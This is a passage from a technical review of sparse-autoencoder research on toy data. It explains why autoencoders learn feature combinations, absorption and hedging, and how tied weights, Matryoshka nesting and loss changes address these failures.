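| Gemma-2-2B, with the penalty | 0.836 | 0.340 | 0.095 |
| Llama-3-8B, BatchTopK | 0.769 | 0.461 | 0.148 |
| Llama-3-8B, with the penalty | 0.762 | 0.316 | 0.070 |

Reconstruction gets only slightly worse, which agrees with the quick trial in the comments on Till's post. The drop in composition is weaker evidence than it looks, because a penalty that pushes directions apart also makes them harder to rebuild from shared pieces, whether or not they match the model's real features. The drop in absorption is more informative, because those tests concern when latents fire on known properties, such as the first letter of a word.

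Even this penalty would not have helped the toy autoencoder, because it is zero for both crosses. In each cross, every latent is perpendicular or opposite to each of the others, so its largest cosine similarity with another latent is zero.

### More colours and more shapes

Anders and colleagues regarded two groups of two as a very special case because it has as many combinations as features. With larger groups, each combination is much rarer than each feature. They expected autoencoders to recover the true features once each combination was rare enough, but they had not tested this and wanted to know how rare the combinations had to be.

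The prediction depends on the number of latents, which they did not specify. With ten colours, ten shapes and 20 latents, an autoencoder cannot give each of the 100 combinations its own latent, and one that learned only 20 of them would reconstruct many inputs badly. With 100 latents, it can represent every combination. If every input still contains one colour and one shape at equal strength, and all the feature directions are perpendicular, a dictionary of combinations again has a 29% lower L1 norm. Rarity alone does not remove that advantage, although it leaves each combination latent with fewer examples to learn from.

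A commenter cited an earlier study by Lee Sharkey and colleagues as some support for the prediction. *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, an interim research report, describes a toy experiment with many more features and dimensions, in which sparse autoencoders recovered the features that had generated the data. Anders welcomed this but noted that most of the report's measures were averages over all features, so a few features that almost always occurred together could have merged without changing the average much. The commenter agreed and suggested building a pair of such features into the data and checking it separately.

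The post had already listed this as a possible exception. If one colour and one shape among many hardly ever appear without each other, the autoencoder might merge those two and still recover every other feature. Peng and colleagues confirm that in the extreme case, where two features always occur together in the training data, no method can separate them. They also prove that when any two features each sometimes occur without the other, a dictionary with fewer latents than features will recover the most common ones, provided that its sparsity is set correctly and its error is close to the minimum. This supports the prediction for narrow autoencoders, but the theorem concerns a fixed cap on the number of active latents, with no L1 penalty. It also excludes sets of directions that can cancel one another out, as red and green do in the toy network.

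Several other questions remained open in March 2024. All four features were equally common, so the experiment could not test Till's second claim, that a rare feature may get no latent. Till pointed this out in the comments and asked for data with unequal frequencies. Anders and colleagues also proposed this, with frequencies roughly following Zipf's law, so that a few features are very common and most are rare. They also wanted to try more than two groups of features and messier superposition, such as ten features in three or four dimensions, where the directions could no longer form neat opposite pairs.

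## Did the data contain any parts to recover?

Anders and colleagues counted the diagonals as a failure because they had built the data from colours and shapes. In a comment under the post, Ali Shehper argued that the result looked more like a success. The autoencoder receives only points in a plane. Infinitely many pairs of perpendicular directions can describe that plane, and the autoencoder has no access to which pair the experimenters used to generate the data. Shehper thought extra terms in the loss would not help because the limitation lies in the data, but he had not formalised or tested the argument.

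His argument is strongest for the equal-strength data, where every input lies on one of the four diagonals. Someone who did not know how the data were generated would probably describe four features, with exactly one in each input. This is simpler than the official description, in which each input contains two features whose strengths always happen to match.

A second commenter, whom Anders addressed as Lawrence, thought the problem was worse than Shehper had suggested because both of the original datasets favour the diagonals. He said that the diagonals are the data's principal components, the directions in which the data vary most, and that they also allow smaller activations, as in the earlier red-triangle example.

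Anders agreed that the features in the equal-strength data were not the ones he had wanted and claimed, so the autoencoder was not really learning combinations. He wished he had started with the independent-strength data. After a month of trying other designs, he also doubted that two groups of mutually exclusive features were the best way to study the question.

Anders did not accept that the choice of directions was harmless in general. Researchers use sparse autoencoders to find the features underlying a network's activity, so they need the autoencoder to learn the original directions. In the toy data, one can recover red by adding half of "red triangle" to half of "red circle". An autoencoder trained on a language model might instead learn latents for "the" in three different contexts, and Anders did not know how to get from those to a feature for "the", if there is one. Shehper pointed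 out that the toy autoencoder had at least kept all four directions, whereas Till had worried about features that get no latent at all. Anders agreed that this was promising.

Another argument for the original directions comes from the toy network that produced the plane. Its output depends on the red, green, triangle and circle directions, which gives them a role that the diagonals lack. But this information is in the network's weights, and the autoencoder trains only on the points. Lee Sharkey, looking back on his early work with sparse autoencoders, similarly criticized the method for finding directions that are separable in the activations, which need not be the ones the network uses.

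Till had noticed that many equal-strength autoencoders missed the diagonals too, and Shehper's defence doesn't cover those either. Anders agreed that these autoencoders' directions seemed optimal for neither the L1 penalty nor the reconstruction error.

### The shape of the data

When the strengths are independent, the points carry information about the original directions. Two independent strengths, each uniform between 0 and 1, fill a square whose sides are parallel to the feature directions. Anders, restating Shehper's argument, pictured the points as scattered throughout a circle. Shehper would be right in that case, because every direction in a circle looks the same.

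Knowing a point's position along the red–green line then doesn't help predict its position along the triangle–circle line. But its position along one diagonal limits its position along the other. The corners of the square are √2 from the centre, so a point that lies a distance s along one diagonal can be at most √2 − s from that diagonal. Independent component analysis, an older method that looks for statistically independent directions, could therefore recover the axes from the points alone. It would fail if the strengths followed a bell curve centred on zero, with green as negative red and circle as negative triangle, because the cloud of points would then be round.

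A sparse autoencoder is trained to find directions that keep the total activation small. Lawrence was right that these are the diagonals, but principal components don't explain why. Both datasets look the same after a quarter turn, so their variance is the same in every direction (1/3, if the network stores each feature with length 1), and neither has a preferred principal component.

Variance depends on squared distances, while the L1 penalty depends on absolute ones, and these do change with direction. The comments do not include the full calculation, but it is short. Suppose the four latents form a cross, turned by an angle θ of up to 45 degrees from the feature directions, and reconstruct every input exactly. The average L1 norm is then

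cos θ + sin²θ / (3 cos θ) for independent strengths

cos θ for equal strengths

The penalty for the first dataset falls steadily from 1 at the axes to 2√2/3, or about 0.943, at the diagonals. For the second dataset, it falls from 1 to 0.707. In both datasets, the cross that matches the true features has the largest penalty. Every input contains both a colour and a shape, so the data are not sparse along those directions.

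### How many single features are enough?

One-hot inputs have the opposite effect. Their average L1 norm is (cos θ + sin θ)/2, which rises from 0.5 at the axes to 0.707 at the diagonals.

| Type of input | Average L1 norm, axes | Average L1 norm, diagonals |
|---|---|---|
| Colour and shape, independent strengths | 1 | 0.943 |
| Colour and shape, equal strengths | 1 | 0.707 |
| Colour or shape alone | 0.5 | 0.707 |

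If a share p of the inputs are one-hot, the average sparsity penalty for the axes is 1 − p/2. With equal strengths, the penalty for the diagonals is 0.707 for any p, so the axes have the lower penalty when p exceeds 2 − √2, or about 59%. With independent strengths, the penalty for the diagonals is 0.943 − 0.236p, so the axes have the lower penalty when p exceeds about 22%, the break-even point mentioned earlier.

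Lawrence's explanation therefore accounts for the combinations learned from the original datasets, but not for those that persisted when 75% of the inputs were one-hot. The autoencoders that still learned combinations had not found the best solution, which also happened in larger synthetic tests.

This conclusion also holds without the simplifying assumption of exact reconstruction. If the latents instead take the activations that minimize the loss on each input, the average loss with 75% one-hot inputs is about 0.48 for the features and 0.57 for the diagonals at λ = 1, the largest value in the sweep.

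The formulas also suggest why training might stop early. When the strengths are independent and fewer than 4/7 of the inputs (about 57%) are one-hot, the diagonals are a local minimum, so turning the cross slightly in either direction raises the penalty. An autoencoder that reaches them at a one-hot share of 50% could easily stay there, even though the features have a lower penalty. At 75% the diagonals are no longer a local minimum, but the slope is gentle, and turning the cross 10 degrees towards the features lowers the penalty by less than 1%. This calculation covers only rotations of the whole cross, and an autoencoder whose latents move separately may get stuck in other ways.

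### What the theory requires

Mathematicians studied when data determine a set of directions long before anyone applied sparse autoencoders to language models. In *Dictionary Identification*, Gribonval and Schnass (2009) asked when the true directions are a local minimum of the L1 norm. They assumed that there are as many directions as dimensions, and that each direction is active at random with normally distributed strength. If the directions do not overlap too much, the true ones are very likely to be a local minimum, and the number of samples needed grows only slightly faster than the number of directions.

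*Local identifiability of l₁-minimization dictionary learning* (2015) gives a sharper condition. If each input has exactly s of K directions active, the true directions are a local minimum when a measure of their overlap is less than

(K − s) / (K − 1)

This limit is 1 when each input contains a single direction and falls to 0 when every input contains all of them. To apply it to the coloured shapes, we can treat green as negative red and circle as negative triangle, which leaves two perpendicular directions with an overlap of zero. One-hot inputs satisfy the condition because their limit is 1. Two-hot inputs have a limit of 0, and the overlap must be less than the limit, so the theorem gives no guarantee for them.

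The theorem assumes normally distributed strengths, for which two-hot inputs form a round cloud and every cross has the same loss. With the uniform strengths used in the experiment, the true features are the cross with the highest loss. But adding even a small share of one-hot inputs makes the features a local minimum, because a small rotation by θ raises the loss on one-hot inputs in proportion to θ and lowers the loss on two-hot inputs only in proportion to θ². Training is still not guaranteed to find the features, since the diagonals may have a lower loss overall.

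More recent work on sparse autoencoders makes similar assumptions. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) proves that features are identifiable if their strengths are never negative, each input contains only a limited number of them, and their directions are almost perpendicular. The planar data violate the last condition, since red and green point in opposite directions. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) warns that the encoder in an ordinary autoencoder, a single nearly linear layer, may be too simple to find the solutions that the classical theory describes. In the plane, though, such an encoder is sufficient, because a ReLU with no bias computes the right activations for either cross.

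### Features as shared edges

The features are unusually hard to see in the plane. *Explaining "Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders"*, a plain-language guide to the 2022 experiment described below, uses a three-dimensional game to illustrate the problem of finding features. One player secretly chooses three features and shows the other many points, each a mixture of at most two features. The other player has to work out the features from the points. If the features are the usual x, y and z axes, the points lie on three flat sheets.

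The features can be found by looking at where the sheets meet. The xy and xz sheets share the x axis, so the features are visible as edges even if no point contains only one feature. This would also work for coloured shapes if the four feature directions were perpendicular and the strengths independent. Red triangles and red circles would fill two different sheets, with red as their common edge. In the toy network's plane, all four kinds of input lie in the same sheet, so there are no such edges to identify the features.

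Perpendicular features would also make the combinations much less useful. Any weighted sum of the four combinations contains as much colour as shape, so no such sum can equal red alone. Anders's method of recovering red from two halves works only because triangle and circle cancel out. If they don't cancel and the decoder has no offset, the best reconstruction of red at strength 1 from the four combinations has a squared error of 1/3.

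The combinations would also fail to reproduce two-hot inputs exactly when the two strengths differ, as when a red triangle has more red than triangle. Their squared error over all two-hot inputs averages at least 1/18, or about 0.056, while the four features have no such error. With a weak enough penalty, the four features would therefore have the lower loss even if the data contained no one-hot inputs. If the two strengths were always equal, the data would still favour the combinations, because the inputs would lie along four lines instead of filling four sheets.

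### 512 features in 256 dimensions

Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge had already tested sparse autoencoders in late 2022, on synthetic data whose features were much easier to identify. The features were 512 random directions in a 256-dimensional space. Each input had five active features on average, with strengths drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and some features were much more common than others. The autoencoder had a ReLU encoder and an L1 penalty, like the one Anders and colleagues later used.

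To measure recovery, they found the latent with the highest cosine similarity to each feature and averaged these similarities over all features. With a suitable penalty, the autoencoder recovered the features almost completely. This slightly surprised them, because they had thought an autoencoder might reconstruct the data well without finding the directions that generated it. A 2023 replication, *Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models*, repeated the experiment and released the code. It also mentions two further replications, by Trenton Bricken and Adam Shai.

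The features in this experiment hardly ever appeared alone, so seeing features in isolation is not necessary for recovery. If all 512 were equally common and independent, each would be alone in about 0.7% of the inputs containing it. In the coloured-shape experiment with 75% one-hot inputs, each feature was alone in 60% of the inputs containing it, and there were still failures.

Under the same assumptions, any particular pair of features recurs much less often than in the original coloured-shape data. A feature occurs with any given other feature in only about 1% of its appearances, whereas red occurs with triangle in half of red's appearances. There are also about 131,000 possible pairs. An autoencoder with 512 latents can represent only a tiny fraction of them, and each pair it did represent would be useful in only about one input in 10,000.

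Sharkey and colleagues reported good recovery across a wide range of penalty coefficients, from about 0.03 to 0.3. They averaged the squared error over the 256 dimensions and the penalty over the latents, so with 512 latents this range is equivalent to λ between about 0.015 and 0.15 in the loss formula given at the start.

Recovery also remained good when the autoencoder had up to eight times as many latents as there were features, although wider autoencoders needed a larger coefficient. Part of this increase is because the penalty was divided by the number of latents, so with eight times as many latents, the coefficient must be eight times larger to give the same λ. Sharkey later called the decision to divide the penalty this way "pretty silly".

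This success is only limited evidence about features that tend to occur together. The experimenters had tried to include correlations, but a reader asked whether their procedure correlated only the features' probabilities, so that once those probabilities are known, the presence of one feature gives no information about the presence of another. The experimenters agreed that it did. They also acknowledged that they had not tried different levels of correlation, so the experiment does not show how strongly two features can be correlated before an autoencoder merges them.

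It also didn't settle what happens when an autoencoder has too few latents. Sharkey and colleagues expected a narrow autoencoder to learn either combinations of correlated features or only the most common features. They planned to detect this by comparing autoencoders of different widths, assuming that a narrow one would agree less with the wider ones. But the highest agreement in their results seems to occur at half the correct width, as the plain-language guide points out. The guide's explanation is that the narrow autoencoder had learned individual features, starting with the most common, and left out the rest.

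## Too many latents, too few latents, and tied weights

The coloured-shape experiment used four latents for four features. We can't match the number of latents to the number of features in a language model, because nobody knows how many features it has. In late 2024, researchers returned to training autoencoders with too many or too few latents on toy data. They had found a fault in autoencoders trained on language models, and a fix that seemed to work only on toy data.

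Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) describe the fault in *A is for Absorption*. An autoencoder trained on the language model Gemma-2-2B had a latent that fired on words starting with S, but not on "short". A second latent, specific to "short", fired instead. Its decoder direction contained some of the "starts with S" direction, and this part accounted for the latent's effect on the model's spelling answers. Chanin and colleagues called this absorption and found it in every autoencoder they tested, more often in wider and sparser ones.

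### A feature that appears only with another

They reproduced the fault with four perpendicular features in a 50-dimensional space, each with strength 1 when present. Feature 0 appeared in 25% of the inputs and features 1, 2 and 3 in 5% each. The autoencoder had four latents and a very weak L1 penalty (coefficient 0.00003).

When the features were independent, the autoencoder recovered all four perfectly, as Till's argument predicts. Features 0 and 1 co-occur in 1.25% of the inputs. At such a low penalty, giving up another feature for a latent that represents the pair would be worthwhile only if that feature appeared in fewer than about two inputs in ten million.

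The experimenters then made a single change, so that feature 1 appeared only when feature 0 was also present, just as "short" always comes with "starts with S". Feature 1 still appeared in 5% of the inputs. The latents for features 2 and 3 stayed clean, but the other two changed. The activations below are from *Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs*, an October 2024 post on the same experiment.

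| Latent | Encoder reads | Decoder writes | Activation on feature 0 alone | Activation on features 0 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | Feature 0 minus feature 1 | Feature 0 | 0.99 | 0 |
| Specific | Feature 1 | Features 0 and 1 | 0 | 1.42 |

The specific latent is a conjunction latent, and its activation of 1.42 is almost exactly the √2 required for a "red triangle" latent. In Till's example, two features used three latents because each could also appear without the other. Here feature 1 never appears alone, so two latents cover every case and no other feature has to lose its latent.

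*A is for Absorption* also includes a proof that absorption lowers the loss. It follows a path from the clean solution to the absorbed one, on which the specific latent writes feature 1 plus a fraction δ of feature 0, and the general latent falls to 1 − δ when both are present. The reconstruction is exact all along the path. The proof lets decoder directions grow longer than 1, so the activations on a pair add up to 2 − δ. If every direction has length 1, the sum is

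1 − δ + √(1 + δ²)

This falls steadily from 2 to √2 as δ goes from 0 to 1. Training can therefore slide from the correct solution into the absorbed one without the loss ever rising. (Later work turned the argument into a theorem on nested pairs.)

### When the pairing is imperfect

*Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs* also covers a looser pairing, in which feature 1 appears alone 5% of the time and with feature 0 the other 95%. The result depended on the L1 coefficient.

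| Input | General latent, L1 0.005 | Specific latent, L1 0.005 | General latent, L1 0.02 | Specific latent, L1 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 0 alone | 1.00 | 0 | 0.98 | 0 |
| Features 0 and 1 | 0.61 | 1.07 | 0 | 1.40 |
| Feature 1 alone | 0 | 0.93 | 0 | 0.70 |

At the lower penalty, the general latent fires whenever feature 0 is present, but more weakly if feature 1 is there too. At the higher penalty, it turns off completely when both are present. The autoencoder then reconstructs the rare inputs with feature 1 alone poorly, because its only latent for them points halfway towards feature 0. The best available activation is 0.71, which loses half of the squared length.

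At the higher penalty, the encoder of the specific latent also responds to feature 0, which did not happen when the pairing was perfect. The post describes this as unexplained, but the activations in the table suggest a reason. The latent has to fire at 0.70 for feature 1 alone and at 1.40 for the pair, so it needs a positive encoder weight on feature 0 to add the other 0.70. With perfect pairing, the latent needs only one activation value, and a weight on feature 1 is enough to produce it.

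Both autoencoders absorbed more than the loss formula in this report predicts. When feature 1 is alone in 5% of its appearances, the formula gives the lowest loss at a δ of about 0.05 for λ = 0.005 and about 0.17 for λ = 0.02. The activations in the table imply a δ of about 0.4 and 1, respectively. Training may have missed the best solution, or the experiment may have scaled the two loss terms differently. Comparing the two penalties is therefore more informative than either coefficient by itself.

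Varying the strength of a feature also makes absorption partial. When feature 1 always came with feature 0, and feature 0 varied with a standard deviation of 0.1, the general latent fired at 0.20 when both features had strength 1. It fired at 0.10 when feature 0 had strength 0.9, and not at all at 0.75. The specific latent outputs the two features in a fixed ratio, so the general latent supplies the rest of feature 0 when there is more of it than that ratio provides.

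Absorption does not require an L1 penalty. *A is for Absorption* reports the same pattern in a BatchTopK autoencoder limited to an average of two active latents per input. It was trained on 12 features, one of which appeared only when another did. The inputs contained 2.14 features on average, so the limit was slightly too low, which is itself a problem because merging two features into one latent leaves room for another active latent.

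### Making each latent write what it reads

The absorbed solution needs an encoder that differs from the decoder, because the general latent reads feature 0 minus feature 1 but writes only feature 0. *Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs* therefore tests tied weights, which force each latent to read and write the same direction. A tied latent that read feature 0 minus feature 1 would also write that difference, so given feature 0 alone, it would output half of feature 0 minus half of feature 1, for a squared error of 0.5.

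The tied autoencoder recovered all four features. It also recovered ten features represented in nine dimensions, where an untied autoencoder still showed absorption. With ten features, the tied autoencoder's reconstruction was no longer perfect, because the features overlapped and a tied encoder cannot adjust its weights to cancel the interference.

Cunningham and colleagues had already used tied weights in 2023, but Bricken and colleagues untied theirs because the encoder and decoder learned different directions when allowed to. Commenters on the post added that untied weights give much sparser activations on real models and that the resulting latents are mostly interpretable. The post's author replied that absorption would also make the directions differ and the activations sparser, so neither result is evidence that untied weights find better features. *Superposition as Lossy Compression*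 (2025) later tied its weights, partly to prevent absorption, even though this might worsen reconstruction.

The post did not test tied weights on the coloured shapes and cautioned that they might not help there. They could not have helped in the two-dimensional version, because both solutions already satisfy the constraint. A "red triangle" latent reads from and writes to the same diagonal, and a "red" latent reads from and writes to the same axis.

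Sparse autoencoders with tied weights still seemed to mix features when trained on Gemma-2-2B. Chanin and Till (2024) suspected that the number of latents was the cause. All the absorption experiments on toy data had used as many latents as features. In *Broken Latents*, published that December, they tried both more latents than features and fewer.

### Eight latents for four features

The first test used four independent, perpendicular features, each present in 20% of the inputs at strength 1, and an untied autoencoder with eight latents. Ideally, four latents would represent the features and the other four would never fire.

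Only two latents died. Of the others, one duplicated another latent, and one represented features 0 and 1 together. Features 0 and 1 also had their own latents, but these did not fire when the combination latent did. This is the solution Till had described ten months earlier, except that every feature kept its own latent.

The combination lowers the penalty by the same amount as in Till's example, an average of λ(2 − √2)q if a share q of the inputs contain both features, and the reconstruction stays exact. In Till's example, this reduction had to outweigh the error from a feature that lost its latent. A spare latent avoids that error, so the combination lowers the loss for any q above zero. The ideal optimum therefore has no minimum co-occurrence rate, and even two independent features that rarely occur together get a combination latent if one is free. This remains true with shrinkage. If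 each latent takes its best activation, the loss falls by (2 − √2)λ − λ²/4 for each input that contains both features. This reduction is positive for every λ below 2, the point at which the single latents would stop firing.

The saving can be very small, however. The table compares it with the total penalty on the two features, assuming they are independent.

| Share of inputs with each feature | Share of inputs with both | Reduction in the penalty on the two features |
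|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4% | 5.9% |
| 5% | 0.25% | 1.5% |
| 1% | 0.01% | 0.3% |

The four features form six pairs, all equally common in this experiment, but the autoencoder learned a latent for only one pair. A latent for features 2 and 3 would have lowered the loss by the same amount again without interfering with the first, and two latents were unused. They probably stayed unused because a latent that never fires receives no gradient from either term of the loss, so training cannot reactivate it. The duplicate latent does not increase the L1 penalty, because two latents at 0.5 have the same total activation as one at 1.

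The formula shows what the loss rewards, but training may find more or fewer combinations than the formula predicts. The formula also assumes that features have fixed strength, as does the encoder a commenter wrote for Till's example.

This result does not contradict the 2022 experiment, in which recovery stayed good with up to eight times as many latents as features. Sharkey and colleagues scored each feature by its best-matching latent, so an autoencoder with a clean direction for every feature gets a perfect score no matter how many combination latents it also has.

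With tied weights, the eight-latent autoencoder learned exactly one latent per feature, and the other four died. A tied combination latent has an encoder direction halfway between two features, so it also fires when either feature appears alone. Suppose it sits beside a clean latent for each feature and the input contains only feature 0. Ignoring offsets, the clean latent for feature 0 fires at 1 and the combination latent at 0.71, and together they reconstruct 1.5 times feature 0 plus 0.5 times feature 1. If both features are present, all three latents fire and the reconstruction is twice as large as the input. The combination latent therefore increases both the error and the penalty.

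Chanin and Till describe this as a bias towards perpendicular latents, because a tied autoencoder has no other way to reduce interference. The bias held up when they made features 1 and 2 appear only with feature 0. The tied autoencoder still had more latents than it needed, and it recovered every feature.

### Five latents for twenty features

An autoencoder for a language model is more likely to have too few latents than too many. To study this case, Chanin and Till built data from 20 perpendicular features, numbered 0 to 19. From feature 0 to feature 19, strength fell from 20 to 1 while the probability of appearing rose to 0.3. An autoencoder with five latents must leave out 15 features, and it loses least by keeping features 4 to 8, which have the largest probability times squared strength. When the features were independent, both tied and untied autoencoders learned exactly those five.

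The tied autoencoder failed once feature 12 had to appear whenever feature 5 or feature 7 did. Feature 12 was too weak to get its own latent, but parts of it were mixed into the latents for features 5 and 7. Each of these two latents also included a small negative component of the other's feature.

The negative pieces compensate for the shared piece of feature 12. When features 5 and 7 are both present, both latents fire and would otherwise add too much of feature 12. The negative pieces also keep the latents perpendicular. If each latent contains a small amount ε of feature 12, their overlap from that source is ε², and about −ε²/2 of the other's feature in each latent cancels it. Because the latents do not overlap, the penalty on overlapping latents that Till proposed in February would do nothing here.

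The problem did show up in the activations. A clean latent always fired at about the same strength, so a histogram of its activations had one peak. The histograms for the two mixed latents had four peaks each. For example, the latent for feature 7 fired strongly when feature 7 was present and weakly when feature 12 appeared without it, which gave two peaks. The negative piece of feature 5 in the latent then split each of those in two.

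Chanin and Till used the weak peaks to design an extra loss term. For each latent, they tracked the highest activation over the past 50 batches and set a threshold at 70% of it. Whenever the latent's activation was below the threshold, the term penalised the squared cosine similarity between the input and the latent's direction. When an input contains feature 12 but not feature 7, the activation of the latent for feature 7 is below the threshold, so the term pushes that latent away from feature 12. They trained for 50 million samples without the term, phased it in over the next 50 million, and trained for another 50 million at its full coefficient of 10,000. The autoencoder then recovered features 4 to 8 cleanly.

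The extra term worked less well in a harder version, where feature 6 was active whenever feature 5 or 7 was and had the largest expected squared size. The ordinary tied autoencoder represented features 5, 6 and 7 with two mixed latents, which freed a latent to represent feature 3. With the extra term, every latent matched a single feature, but none matched feature 6. Chanin and Till thought the term had probably made it hard for the latent on feature 3 to move. The outcome was the same when they represented the 20 features in 19 dimensions. An autoencoder can thus have five clean latents and still lack the most important feature in the data, and checking only the latents would not reveal this.

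The method did not work on language models. Chanin and Till suspected that the peaks in real activation histograms overlap, which leaves no obvious place for a threshold, or that too many features are mixed into each latent. They also doubted that the highest peak always belongs to the feature a latent should represent. It does in the toy data because the experimenters gave each feature a fixed strength.

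### A single latent

Chanin and Till tested whether an even narrower autoencoder, with room only for the general feature, would avoid the problem. They used one latent and four features of strength 1. Feature 0 appeared in 30% of the inputs. Features 1 and 2 could appear only when feature 0 was present, each with probability 0.4, and feature 3 appeared independently in 20% of the inputs.

The latent mixed features 1 and 2 into feature 0 but left out feature 3. Tied and untied autoencoders learned nearly the same direction. Tying the weights could not help because the encoder and decoder already matched.

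The latent learns a mixture because mixing lowers the squared error. If we ignore the penalty and the decoder's offset, a latent that writes feature 0 alone has an average squared error of 0.8 on inputs containing feature 0, because it misses every appearance of features 1 and 2. The best single direction has a cosine similarity of 0.83 with feature 0 and 0.40 with each of the others, and lowers the error to 0.41. The sparsity penalty does little to discourage the mixture, since the mixed latent fires on the same inputs as the latent for feature 0 alone and its average activation rises only from 1 to about 1.14.

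Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) named this effect hedging in *Feature Hedging* and showed it with only two features and one latent. When the second feature appeared in 20% of the first's appearances and never without it, the latent's cosine similarity with the second was about a quarter of its similarity with the first, close to the 0.24 given by the calculation above. For rarer features, the ratio is close to the conditional probability itself, so it is only about 5% for a specific feature that accompanies a general one 5% of the time. This agrees with a caveat in *Broken Latents* that the problem should be milder if general features mostly appear without any particular specific one.

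Hedging can also occur when two features are correlated but neither implies the other. In another test, the second feature had a 20% chance of appearing when the first was present and a 10% chance when it was absent. The latent mixed the two at an L1 coefficient of 0.001 but not at 0.1, because a mixed latent also fires on the second feature alone and a strong penalty reduces that firing. When the two probabilities were swapped, the latent included a negative amount of the second feature, and a stronger penalty didn't change this. Adding a second latent stopped the mixing in both cases, even at the low penalty.

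Hedging and absorption thus respond to width in opposite ways.

| | Absorption | Hedging |
|---|---|---|
| Part of the training objective responsible | Sparsity | Squared error |
| Relation between the features | One implies the other | Any correlation |
| Encoder and decoder of the general latent | Differ | Match |
| Effect of adding latents | Worse | Better |

If partial absorption counts, the first entry in the second row is too strict, because partial absorption also occurred in the test with 95% co-occurrence, where there was no strict implication.

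*Feature Hedging* estimates hedging in language models by adding 64 latents to a trained autoencoder, training it further, and measuring how far the old decoder directions move along the new ones. On Gemma-2-2B, the shift was much larger for autoencoders with 4,096 latents or fewer, but still above the level expected by chance at 65,536, the widest tested. Making an autoencoder narrower to avoid absorption would therefore increase hedging.

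### Nested autoencoders

The single-latent result matters for Matryoshka autoencoders, which Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) proposed in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* as a remedy for absorption and for combinations such as "red triangle". The latents have a fixed order. The first few must reconstruct the input by themselves, as must a larger group that includes them, and so on up to the full width. If the latent for "starts with S" is in the first group, it must fire on "short" even when a later latent represents that word, because otherwise the first group would reconstruct "short" badly.

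In a toy model with a tree of general and specific features, an ordinary autoencoder showed absorption, while the Matryoshka version recovered the features almost exactly. Bussmann and colleagues noted that some latents remained slightly similar to the wrong features. *Broken Latents* attributes this to the first group of latents, which is in effect a very narrow autoencoder and so mixes specific features into its general latents. Chanin and Till still considered the Matryoshka approach promising but cautioned against assuming that its latents match the true features.

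The two errors have opposite signs. Hedging adds some of the specific feature to the general latent's encoder, and absorption subtracts some. *Feature Hedging* exploits this by giving the loss of the inner group an adjustable weight β. In a toy model with one general feature and three specific ones, each present in 15% of the general feature's appearances, a β of 0.25 made the errors nearly cancel. (Training started from the correct solution, so this shows that the solution is close to stable, and not that training would find it from a random start.)

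The balance depends on how common each specific feature is. When the three specific features accompanied the general feature 2%, 20% and 50% of the time, no single β suited them all. The best value was about 0.17, which left slight absorption of the rarest feature and slight hedging of the most common. On Gemma-2-2B, with five nested groups, weighting each group's loss at about 0.75 times the next larger group's gave better results on several benchmarks than an ordinary autoencoder or a standard Matryoshka one.

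## Sparsity set too tight on correlated features

Hedging occurs when an autoencoder has no latent for a feature that is correlated with another. Something similar can happen when every feature has its own latent but too few latents are allowed to fire at once. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, tested this on data with a known average number of features per input, which they call the true L0.

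The smallest model has five perpendicular features in a 20-dimensional space. Each appears in 40% of inputs, so the true L0 is 2. Feature 0 is positively correlated with each of the other four, which are not correlated with one another. The autoencoder has five latents and uses BatchTopK, so the experimenters could set its average L0 to any value, including a fraction.

The autoencoder recovered all five features with L0 at 2, but not with L0 at 1.8. At 1.8, the latents for features 1 to 4 each picked up a positive amount of feature 0 and nothing of one another. When the correlations were made negative, the same latents picked up a negative amount of feature 0. Training at 1.8 started from the correct solution, so the loss itself pulled the latents away from the features, and an unlucky initialisation cannot explain the result.

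### One latent for two features

The pull is easiest to calculate in the setting of *Feature Hedging*, with two perpendicular features of strength 1 and a single latent. Suppose the second feature appears only with the first. Let p be the share of inputs that contain the first feature alone and q the share that contain both. If the latent's direction is at an angle φ to the first feature, the average squared error is

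p sin²φ + q(1 − sin 2φ)

When φ is zero, the latent writes only the first feature and the error is q. A small tilt towards the second feature reduces the q term in proportion to φ but raises the p term only in proportion to φ². Some tilt therefore always helps, and the best angle satisfies

tan 2φ = 2q/p

This is equivalent to a quadratic equation that Chanin and colleagues give in the blog post that preceded the paper. The latent is clean only if q is zero. The paper plots the loss for two pairs of values, for which the formula gives these directions:

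| First feature alone (p) | Both features (q) | Best angle | Cosine with first | Cosine with second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 17° | 0.96 | 0.29 |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 40° | 0.76 | 0.65 |

In both cases, Chanin and colleagues found the minimum in the same place with an L1 coefficient of 0.1 as with no penalty.

When the two features were independent, the latent matched the first one exactly. The second feature appeared in the decoder's offset at a strength of 0.2, equal to its frequency. The decoder adds this offset to every reconstruction, so it behaves like a latent that always fires.

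This suggests why the sign of the mixture follows the sign of the correlation. Suppose the latent fires at a fixed strength whenever the first feature is present. The best offset then contains the average amount of the second feature in inputs without the first feature, and the latent adds the difference between that average and the average in inputs with the first feature.

| Chance of second feature when first is present | Chance when first is absent | Offset writes | Latent adds |
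|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.1 |

Chanin and colleagues tested all four cases, and at a low L1 penalty the signs match the table. The second case gave the earlier ratio of about a quarter, which exceeds 0.2 because a mixed latent also fires more strongly when both features are present.

The hedging test described earlier adds latents to a trained autoencoder. It tracks decoder directions because absorption would change only the general latent's encoder. Chanin and colleagues also added a single latent to an autoencoder with 8,192 latents for Gemma-2-2B. The new latent fired on links to CSS style sheets in web pages. Among the old latents, the one whose decoder lost the most of the new latent's direction fired on "rel", an attribute of such links.

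Chanin and colleagues also tried to remove hedging by changing the error term. Squaring penalises one large error more than several small ones, so training favours a latent that is less accurate on the first feature but doesn't miss the second completely. With the unsquared length of the error, the clean direction has the lowest loss in the one-latent example if q is below about 0.71p. They trained with the squared error first and then switched to the unsquared one, a method they call snap loss.

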